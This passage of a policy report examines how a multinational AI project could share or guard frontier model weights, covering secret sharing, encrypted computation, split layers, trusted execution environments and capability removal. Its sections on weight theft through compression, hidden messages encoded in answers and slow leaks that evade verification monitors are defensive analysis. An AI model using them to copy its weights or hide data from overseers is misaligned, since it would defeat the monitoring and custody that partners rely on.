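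Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. The project could rule these out with Shamir's method of giving an important member several shares. In his example, a company president has three shares, each vice-president has two and each executive has one, and signing a cheque takes three shares.

Suppose the United States receives w shares and the other eight founders receive one each. The threshold must be w + 5 for the United States and any five others to open the file, and it must be more than 8 to stop the other eight from opening it alone. The smallest whole number that satisfies both conditions is w = 4, which sets the threshold at nine of the twelve shares. Six members must still agree, and the United States must now be one of them.

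| Rule | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| One share each, threshold six | Any six founders | Any four founders |
| Four American shares, one for each other founder, threshold nine | The United States and any five others | The United States alone, or any four others |
| Forethought's rule for major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | The United States alone, any four founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |

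The weighted shares come closer to Forethought's voting rule, because the United States would have 52% of the votes and nobody could reach two-thirds without it. But if the other eight founders split their 15% equally and all equity carries a vote, the United States and five of them could open the file after losing the vote with about 61%. All nine founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds. The project could give shares to every voting country, but it would have to reissue them each time a country bought more equity.

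An American veto also creates a risk of losing access to the file. If the United States left the project and destroyed its four shares, the other eight founders could never open the encrypted file again. Equal shares avoid this danger but let six other founders open the file without the United States, so one key can't provide both the veto and protection against an American withdrawal.

When a member leaves, the others can draw a new polynomial through the same secret and replace their shares with new ones that don't work with the old. Shamir recommends doing this frequently, because a thief would then have to steal enough shares from the same set. But the departing member's share still works with any old shares the others keep, so they have to delete them. If the departing member saw the key while the project was using it, new shares don't help. The project then has to encrypt the weights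 again with a different key, and the member can still decrypt any old encrypted copy it kept.

### Why the lock opens when the model runs

In Shamir's cheque-signing example, a machine reads three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the secret key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. The key exists in one place only for a moment, whereas a model that serves the public has to stay decrypted in the data centre's memory all day, where the host could access it.

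Founders also can't approve every restart by hand, because a large service constantly loads the model onto new machines. They would probably instead approve a period of use, during which the data centre keeps the key or the decrypted weights. The shared key therefore lets them block the model from starting but gives them very little control afterwards.

The scheme can still protect backups, copies in transit, and old versions that nobody runs. It also suits a model that the founders judge too dangerous to use but don't want to delete. For a model in daily use, the project could load the weights only inside protected processors like those in a sealed machine. The partners would then have to trust the hardware instead of the host.

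### Stopping a model that is already running

The founders' kill switches would give them a veto that still works after the weights are loaded, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. Its alternative, credited to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the project's graphics processors and be able to destroy its share if it believes that others have broken the agreement.

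Under this variant, one member's grievance is less likely to bring down the whole project, but the host is less restrained. If each founder owned the processors on its own territory, the other eight could destroy only the half of the processors outside the United States. The United States could keep using the current model and would mainly lose capacity to train the next one. If the partners owned processors in American buildings, their destruction mechanism would have to work even if the people guarding the processors opposed it.

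Like a sealed machine, the data centres could also be designed to shut down unless six founders signed a renewal every week. Four founders could then stop the model by withholding their signatures, and the host couldn't keep it running by cutting the communication line. But the host could try to alter the software that checks for the renewal.

### Computing with shares

Secure multi-party computation lets partners calculate with divided numbers without putting them back together. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7 and two partners hold it as shares of 10 and 14, which add up to 24, or 7 when numbers wrap around at 17. Neither share reveals the weight. To add two secret numbers, each partner adds its own shares of them.

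To multiply, the partners need some prepared random numbers. Say that they want to multiply the weight w = 7 by an input x = 3 that they have also divided. Beforehand, they receive shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a × b = c, for example 2, 5 and 10. They reveal w − a, which is 5, and x − b, which is −2 or 15. These differences say nothing about w or x because a and b are random and the partners use them only once. The product is

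w × x = c + (w − a) × b + (x − b) × a + (w − a) × (x − b)

or 10 + 25 + 30 + 75 = 140, which leaves 4 after division by 17. The direct calculation, 7 × 3 = 21, also leaves 4. The only secret numbers on the right-hand side are a, b and c, so each partner can calculate a share of the product from its own shares of those.

A language model needs billions of multiplications like this one, along with operations such as comparing numbers, which take more elaborate exchanges. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, while keeping both the weights and the user's prompt secret. Their system used three parties and assumed that all of them followed the protocol. It took around five minutes to produce each token, the fragment of a word that a model writes at each step, so an answer of 300 tokens would take about 25 hours. According to *From Models to Services*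 (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, this was the first test on a model of that size. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a later system that ran the same model on ordinary processors.

Graphics processors have made the method much faster. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, used two servers with one graphics processor each and measured the time to process a text of 128 tokens:

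| Model | Time | Data exchanged | Prepared key material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.1 seconds | 0.9 GB | 13.7 GB |
| BERT-large | 3.0 seconds | 2.4 GB | 37.1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 GB | 65.7 GB |

These models are old and small. BERT-base, for instance, dates from 2018 and has about 110 million weights. Ma and colleagues also ran Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The servers have to prepare new key material for every run, because reusing a random mask would reveal how secret numbers are related.

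Distance between the servers adds to the running time. For two servers on a wide-area network, Ma and colleagues project times of 9.9 seconds for BERT-base and 23.4 seconds for BERT-large. They assume a delay of 4 milliseconds, in which a signal travels about 800 kilometres through optical fibre. Each exchange between partners in Washington and Tokyo would take far longer.

Unless stated otherwise, the *FuseFSS* figures also assume that the model is public and only the user's text is secret. The method can work with divided weights, but it may not run at the same speed. In other systems, one server holds all the weights. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), for example, hides the user's text from the server and the weights from the user. This would prevent the host from reading a partner's questions, but the host would still hold the whole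 model. Ma and colleagues warn that private questions may make it harder to monitor for misuse, and suggest limiting the number of questions and checking answers when the system reveals them.

Nine founders would probably not all take part in the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured how running time rises with each added party, excluding network delays. One small neural network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, and a more demanding one took 0.5 seconds with two and 1.8 with four. A project could let two or three governments run the model for everyone, but the others would have to trust them not to pool their shares.

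### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs less communication between the parties. A user encrypts the text and sends it to a server, which adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, so the server has to refresh it regularly with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. The server also has to use polynomials to approximate functions that it can't calculate directly, such as exponentials.

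The method has improved quickly. THOR, a system from 2025, took about ten minutes to run BERT-base on an A100 graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of under 25 seconds on one A100. It also reports tests of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on a text with 128 secret tokens. Reading the text took 94.5 seconds on one H100 processor, 25.3 seconds on eight, and 21.6 seconds on eight processors of a newer type. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system took 366.4 seconds for the same model and text length on one H100.

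Without encryption, an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory, and the whole calculation need not take much longer. The fastest single-processor result is therefore probably around 10,000 times slower than unencrypted use. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need more than three hours on one H100 to process a paragraph. Many large models save work by using only some of their weights for each token, but they would probably lose that saving because the server can't select the right weights without access to the text.

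Another problem is that these timings are for encrypting the questions, whereas a joint project needs to protect the weights. Fan and colleagues state that the server holds the weights unencrypted and that their system doesn't protect them, so the host could copy the model at any time. A project could instead encrypt only the weights, which *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes as one of two common set-ups. The machine running the model would then see the questions but not the weights. Encrypting both would hide more, but *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* notes that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than other operations.

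When the weights are encrypted, someone still has to decrypt the model's answers. The founders could divide that key among themselves too, so that six of them would have to cooperate to read an answer. But the same key also decrypts the weights, so six founders who cooperate thousands of times a day to read answers could, just once, decrypt the weights instead and take the model.

### Giving each partner some of the layers

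A language model passes text through its layers in order, so partners can run different layers on different machines. The first partner runs the text through the early layers and sends the resulting activations to the next partner. The machines do ordinary arithmetic, and most of the extra time comes from communication over the network. Petals, a system that splits models among volunteers' computers, has reached six tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights.

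Petals has no way to stop participants from assembling the model. A participant could copy one set of layers, leave, rejoin under another name and copy the next set. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps changing the weights so that layers copied at different times don't work together. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, which develops methods for training models across many owners' computers.

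The idea works even with single numbers. Suppose the first partner multiplies by 6 and the second by 5, for a combined factor of 30. The first partner picks a random number, say 2, and sends it to the second. The first now multiplies by 12 and the second by 2.5, which still makes 30, and both discard the 2. At the next change the random number is 5, so the partners now multiply by 60 and 0.5. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.5 gets 6 instead of 30, so the model is useless.

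Real layers contain grids of numbers, so the system uses a random grid T and its inverse T⁻¹, which cancel each other out:

(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

V is at the end of one partner's layers, and U is at the start of the next partner's. A newcomer has to wait for two changes before joining. Otherwise, it could collect layers from consecutive periods and work out the single random matrix that separates them.

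Long and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of each partner's weights. Making a change every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3% and graphics memory use by about 10%. When they trained GPT-2-type models, the changes added 1.6% to the training time.

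In a test attack on the system, researchers stitched together Llama layers from different periods. The stitched model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights. Training it back to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. That would deter a small group of volunteers, but a government would still gain a lot by saving 40% of the cost of a frontier model.

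Long and colleagues assume many small participants and an honest majority. They estimate the chance that an attacker eventually obtains a matching set of layers as

(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

where T is now the number of periods, p the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each set of layers, and S the number of sets. Take ten sets with five copies each and an attacker with 1% of the machines. Over a year of 30-second periods, the chance is about 0.6%. If the attacker has 10% of the machines, 3pR is more than 1 and the formula no longer offers any reassurance. In a project with nine founders, an equal share is already 11%, and Forethought would put half of the computing power in the United States.

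A joint project knows who its members are, so it could assign each government a fixed set of layers. That would prevent a member from rejoining under another name, but a host with half of the layers would still have a large part of the model in layers that match each other. The 60% figure comes from models with a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to replace the other half.

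The changing weights have another weakness. An attacker that sees the activations the same text produces in two periods may be able to calculate the grid that connects them and make the stolen layers fit. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent. A government that runs layers and asks the model questions would be better placed to try it than a volunteer, because it could send the same text twice. Long and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine and excluded attacks that exploit timing or memory use.

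Long and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model. A partner looking for a backdoor needs the white-box access that this system is meant to prevent. Long and colleagues propose that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish measurements, but this gives the partner much the same evidence as seeing only the model's answers.

### Collusion, departures and copies from training

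Each method fails under different conditions:

| Method | Partners that collude | A partner that leaves or loses its part | A host that kept a copy from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key, equal shares | Any six of nine can open the file | The other founders can still open it if no more than three shares are missing | No protection |
| Multi-party computation with two servers | The two operators can rebuild the weights | The model stops, and the weights are lost unless the project has a backup | No protection |
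| Homomorphic encryption with encrypted weights and a shared key | Enough key-holders to read an answer can also open the weights | The calculation can continue, but the answers stay unreadable if too few key-holders remain | No protection |
| Split layers with changing weights | Partners that together hold every set of layers can assemble the model | Other copies of its layers take over | Protection only if the partners split the model from the start of training |

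Protecting against departures tends to weaken protection against collusion. When the layers are split among partners, extra copies keep the model running if one partner leaves, but they also give an attacker more places to find each set. In the example with ten sets of layers, doubling the number of copies multiplies the upper limit on the attacker's chance of finding all ten by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This raises the limit from 0.6% to above 100%, where it is no longer useful.

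The last column matters most for a project with a single host. If the host trained the model on its own machines, it had the readable weights before anyone created a key or split the weights. It could give the partners their shares and keep a full copy elsewhere, and no later calculation would reveal that copy. The partners could instead train the model under encryption from the start, but if encryption slowed training as much as it slows the model's reading of a text, a three-month run would take about 2,500 years.

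Of these methods, only splitting the layers among partners from the first day of training avoids a complete readable copy at reasonable cost, and Long and colleagues have tried it only in simulation with small models. If a project trains at one site instead, its partners must watch that site from the first saved version until the final weights are encrypted, and account for every intermediate version.

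## Running the weights on a partner's site without handing them over

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected part of the processor in a sealed machine. A partner can run a model inside one at nearly full speed, which is impossible with encrypted computation, but everyone has to trust the company that made the processor.

### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for this arrangement. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. They wrote the design mainly with cloud services in mind, but list installation on a customer's own premises as one of its uses. If the owner is the laboratory or government that controls the original weights, the process goes like this:

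1. The owner and the partner agree on a small program that will load and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so both can read its source code.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the file to the partner, which can store it on ordinary disks. The key goes into a key service, a system that releases keys only under set conditions.
3. The partner starts the program inside a TEE. The processor computes hashes of the program and the software beneath it, then signs them. This signed statement is called an attestation, and it includes a new public key whose private half stays inside the TEE.
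4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed program. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it over. Anyone who intercepts the message can't open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model. Questions and answers pass through one fixed channel.
6. To end the arrangement, the owner tells the key service to refuse further requests from that machine.

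Reading the source code is not enough, because a party that compiles it into a program alone could add a hidden function. The owner could add one that records the partner's questions, and the partner could add one that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

A language model does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor, separate from the computer's main processor. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that a program on the main processor also handles the weights and the user's text, so protecting only the graphics processor isn't enough. Current systems therefore use a trusted execution environment (TEE) on each processor and encrypt the link between them.

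An attestation proves which program started, but that program may still have a flaw. Even after engineers release a corrected version, the partner could start the old one, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The owner therefore has to remove each faulty version from the key service's approved list.

### Where the key is kept

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

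| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that runs the model | The company may already support attestation | The company, or an intruder with an administrator's account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the owner controls | Nobody at the site can change the rules | The owner has to build a secure key service and protect its connection to the site |
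| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected area | It is difficult to build, and the key is in the partner's building |

They conclude that a site needs the third arrangement to reach SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop state attackers. In a joint project, this creates a conflict between security and the owner's control. An owner that keeps the key on its own machine can refuse to release it the next time the partner restarts the model, but it loses that option if the key is already inside the partner's machine.

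The reference design also sets no time limit on the partner's access. To grant access 30 days at a time, the project would have to make the program erase the key and the weights unless it received a new signed permission. The program would need a clock that the partner couldn't turn back. Alternatively, the program could count its answers and stop after a million, but the partner must not be able to reset the count by restoring an earlier state of the machine.

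Without such a rule, a partner that has lost permission could keep using the model until it next had to restart the machine. It would also still have the encrypted file, and could store it for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn thieves may do.

One suggestion for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline and connect it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. Nine founding governments could also divide the key among themselves, so that six of them would have to approve each time the model is started.

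### The cost in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. Earlier tests used a single H100, an older Nvidia processor. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers two models that stayed in memory. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory.

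| Workload | Processors | Loss of output per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 229 billion weights, well configured | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same model, well configured | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Small model on standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 21.1% |
| Several models, swapped in and out | One H100 | About 31–41% |

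Martínez Ibarra and colleagues state their result the other way round, as 45–70% more output without protection.

Asad and Grunseid found that protection barely slows the arithmetic inside a graphics processor. The delay comes from encrypting everything that travels between processors. Each instruction to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model needs many instructions to produce each token. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, sending them one at a time made the protected machine 2.4 times slower than the unprotected one. Bundling the instructions together reduced the slowdown to 4%.

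Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they took the security of the hardware as given.

The training result matters because a host that trains a model in the ordinary way can read the weights from the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose training inside a TEE for models so dangerous that even their owner should not have direct access to the weights. With an overhead of 10–13%, a 90-day training run would take 9 to 13 days longer. But Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion weights on one machine and didn't measure traffic between machines, which a frontier training run depends on.

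### The partner owns the building

The central weakness of a sealed deployment is that the partner owns the building and the hardware. The partner decides who enters the room and can buy identical machines to practise attacks on. Confidential computing, the industry's term for running work inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth. This may be enough to protect a bank's customer records, but a government that extracted a frontier model's weights could save the cost of training its own, so it can afford to spend a great deal on the attempt.

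In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protections in Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks required physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost about a thousand dollars at most. WireTap and TEE.fail also exposed keys that processors use to sign attestations. A partner with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the owner's key service would then send it the decryption key for the weights. The attacks also matter for AI models run on graphics processors, because a protected graphics processor relies on a protected main processor.

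Intel and AMD have said that their products aren't designed to stop attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware. That is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building and its customers mainly fear hackers, but it is a problem for a model owner whose weights run on hardware in a foreign ministry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's requirements for security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) include protection against physical attacks, so a standard trusted execution environment (TEE) in a partner's building would not meet them.

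An owner could post its own guards beside the machine, or put it in a data centre that a third party runs in the partner's country. Both options make tampering harder, but they also reduce the independence the partner wanted the machine for. The partner's police could still seize the building in a crisis. A sealed machine therefore protects better against a partner's dishonest employees than against the partner itself.

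### Location checks, joint permission and sealed enclosures

Several additions would make a sealed machine harder to move or misuse. One is a location check, which relies on the time signals take to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a processor that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres of cable away. The processor has to sign its answer with a key that can't leave it, or a computer closer to the server could answer on its behalf.

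Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country its processors were in. Geofencing would go further by preventing a processor from working outside an approved area. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists geofencing among the ways hardware could help stop sanctions evasion. Either measure could reveal that a partner had moved its machine to another country, but not that the partner was tampering with it at the approved site.

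A processor could also require signed permission from several governments before running a model. A project can already put this rule into its key service, but a partner that extracts the key can then run the model on any other computer. If the rule were built into processors, the partner would need permission even with the key, unless it moved the weights to older processors without that feature.

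Tamper-evident enclosures show whether someone has opened a machine, but the weights may be stolen before an inspector finds the broken seal. Banks use small devices that erase their keys when someone opens them, and the same design would protect weights better than a seal. An AI server is harder to enclose because it produces a lot of heat and technicians have to replace failed parts. A false alarm would also shut down the partner's model.

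The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) combines these ideas. Each AI processor would share a tamper-evident enclosure with a secure companion processor, which would check that the AI processor's work followed agreed rules. The guarantees are called "flexible" because the parties could update the rules later. Gomes suggests using hardware of this kind to log training runs and limit the computing power available to jobs that lack an attestation. This could stop a partner from fine-tuning a model that it had permission only to run.

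| Measure | Available now | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments | Main processors and graphics processors with TEEs and attestation | Dependable protection against a state that owns the machine |
| Location checks | Optional software that reports the country | Processors that refuse to work in the wrong place |
| Permission from several parties | Divided keys and key services with agreed rules | AI processors that enforce the rule themselves |
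| Tamper-evident enclosures | Seals, and small devices that erase their keys | Enclosures for whole AI servers |
| FlexHEG | – | The complete system |

Commercial services based on TEEs also exist, but they don't necessarily protect the weights. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that hides customers' questions and the answers they receive from everyone who runs it, including Cohere. Anthropic says it is "researching and building" the technology, and lists the security of its weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it.

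### Limits on outgoing data

If a site limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy out a 1-terabyte model, assuming the thief can use the entire allowance and doesn't shrink the file first.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a more general formula for the number of days:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the fraction of that data that can carry hidden weights. If the defenders have a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 100-day theft succeeds about 37% of the time and a 14-day theft about 87%.

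Services already compress weights to a few bits each, but they need the compressed model to stay fast enough to use. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage afterwards with some additional training. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

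They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. This estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and it doesn't show that a model rebuilt from them would still work well.

Brown and colleagues preferred watermarks in the weights to the other defences they tested. These watermarks are cheap and fairly hard to remove. A joint project could mark each partner's copy differently. If a stolen model later appeared, the mark would show which site it came from, but not whether the partner or an outside thief had taken it.

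Defenders can use compression too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model restate them briefly and then compressing the text. A service that needed 10 gigabytes a day for its answers could then lower its limit on outgoing data to 0.3 gigabytes a day, and copying out 1 terabyte of weights would take about nine years.

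In one experiment, a small model improved its answers by asking a larger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits had to leave the larger model's site. On a set of school maths problems that only the larger models had solved, the small model got 23.3% right with this help. It got 19.1% right when it answered the questions itself, so most of the gain didn't come from the larger model. On a harder set of competition problems, it did better without the larger model's help.

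### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

A network filter can block a file of weights, but it has to let the service's answers through. Software that has taken over the server could hide data in those answers through its choice of words. For example, where "large" and "big" fit a sentence equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the sentence would look normal to a reader.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's output. A model picks each token using computer-generated random numbers, so a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same numbers and should usually get the same token. For a model with 30 billion weights, the paper estimates that this check would leave a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, slowing the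 theft at least 200-fold.

For a model with a trillion weights and a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, compression and verification change the time as follows:

| Weights after compression | File size | Thief uses the whole limit | Thief can use 0.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits each | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 55 years |
| 1.15 bits each, as in the small-model test | 144 GB | 14 days | 8 years |
| 0.1 bits each, an extrapolation | 12.5 GB | 30 hours | 250 days |

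The check is hard to use as an alarm because honest servers sometimes produce mismatches too. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. When they set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 answers triggered it.

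The alternative from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues adds up weak evidence over many answers. In their experiments, it raised no false alarms and caught every simulated thief who didn't know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the numbers could stay hidden by leaking more slowly, and on one model the method missed all of them. They conclude that verification can limit the hidden channel but not remove it. Some of the missed leaks would steal a whole model very slowly, but are fast enough to steal small secrets.

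This is a serious problem for a sealed deployment, because the partner already has the encrypted weights and needs only the key. At 0.03 bits per token, one of the rates that escaped detection, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary answers. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect weights much better on the owner's site than on a partner's site, where the project has to keep the key out of reach of any software that writes answers.

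Verification also affects the partner's privacy, because the second server has to receive the partner's questions. If the owner ran that server, the owner could read them. The project could put the server in another TEE at the partner's site, but then the partner would own the hardware used to check on it.

### Los Alamos and classified networks

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has run a frontier company's model on its own supercomputer. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, 2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models there. According to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in a LessWrong post by van der Weij, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and the weights in locked metal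 briefcases.

By August, the model, o3, was running on the Venado supercomputer on a classified network, according to an announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine and use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

The weights are thus physically on a government site, but the announcement doesn't specify who administers them, whether they are encrypted on Venado, who holds any key, or what happens to the files when the agreement ends. The briefcases are evidence of careful transport, but not of protection after installation.

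In February 2026, OpenAI also agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks. It described the deployment as cloud-only, with OpenAI running the safety software and keeping its security-cleared employees involved. This suggests the company maintains the models and has more control than a supplier that hands over a disk. It is unclear from the public description who holds the keys to the weights or who can physically reach the servers, since a cloud for classified work may be in a government-controlled building.

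Both agreements are between an American company and its own government, which can prosecute thieves and give the company's employees security clearances. A foreign partner would offer neither assurance. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the internet, so a machine on one couldn't get a renewal every 30 days from a key service at the owner's headquarters. Someone would have to carry each renewal in, or the key service would have to be on the partner's site.

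## Sharing a model with some capabilities left out

A sealed machine at a partner's site has to keep the weights secret from the partner itself. A project can avoid that problem by giving the partner a copy to keep of a model that lacks the most dangerous abilities. The party that shared it still can't recall the copy, but a partner that breaks the agreement gains less than it would from the full model.

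| Approach | What the project trains | What the partner receives | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller version | Nothing extra for an older version, or a separate small model | All the weights of a weaker model | The newest or largest model |
| Filtered training data | A separate model for each set of abilities | A model that never saw the dangerous text | The text, and any model trained on it |
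| Removable weights | One model that learns the dangerous subject in a reserved group of weights | The model without that group | The reserved weights |
| Optional modules | A shared base model, plus a module for each private dataset | The base and the modules that the agreement allows | The other modules and their data |

### Older and smaller versions

A project can give partners the weights of an older or smaller model and offer its newest and largest model only through hosted access. This requires no new research. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes something similar for public releases, but accepts that some future models may be too capable for any form of open release. Developers would publish the weights of most models, let only vetted researchers download riskier ones, and offer sandboxes in which people can work with a model without getting access to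 its weights.

Age and size are imprecise criteria for choosing which model to share. A smaller model is usually worse at everything, so it may be less useful to hackers but also worse at the medical translation a partner wants. Özcan and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect guide to danger and that developers disagree about where to draw the line. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the same risks as Anthropic's tests, but partners could have a similar dispute over whether last year's model is safe to share. Withholding a model also gains the project little if freely available models already match it.

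### Leaving text out of the training data

A developer can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filtering software first flagged every document that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. With the weak filter, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored about half of them. This two-step filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

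The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood about 10,000 training steps, over ten times as many as models with the best earlier safeguards.

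Having to retrain the model to restore the missing capabilities would discourage an amateur much more than a government. The retraining took about 17 hours on two H200 processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That is a small sum for a government, and a government with a weapons laboratory may have better documents in its archives.

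Newer methods make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and in their largest models it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular training steps designed to make the model worse at medicine. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

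Some developers already filter the training data of models they publish. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes.

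### Confining knowledge to weights the host can delete

Filtering requires a new training run for each version of the model. The filter has to find nearly all the dangerous text, and it also discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but then over half of the documents it flags are harmless.

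Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tackles both problems. The developer trains one model on everything but controls which weights each text updates. It can then delete from a partner's copy the weights trained on the dangerous subject, and keep the full version for itself.

Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the subject they want to remove, then train the model as follows:

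- Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole model, but the developer sets the slope of the error to zero for all weights outside the reserved group. Only the reserved weights change.
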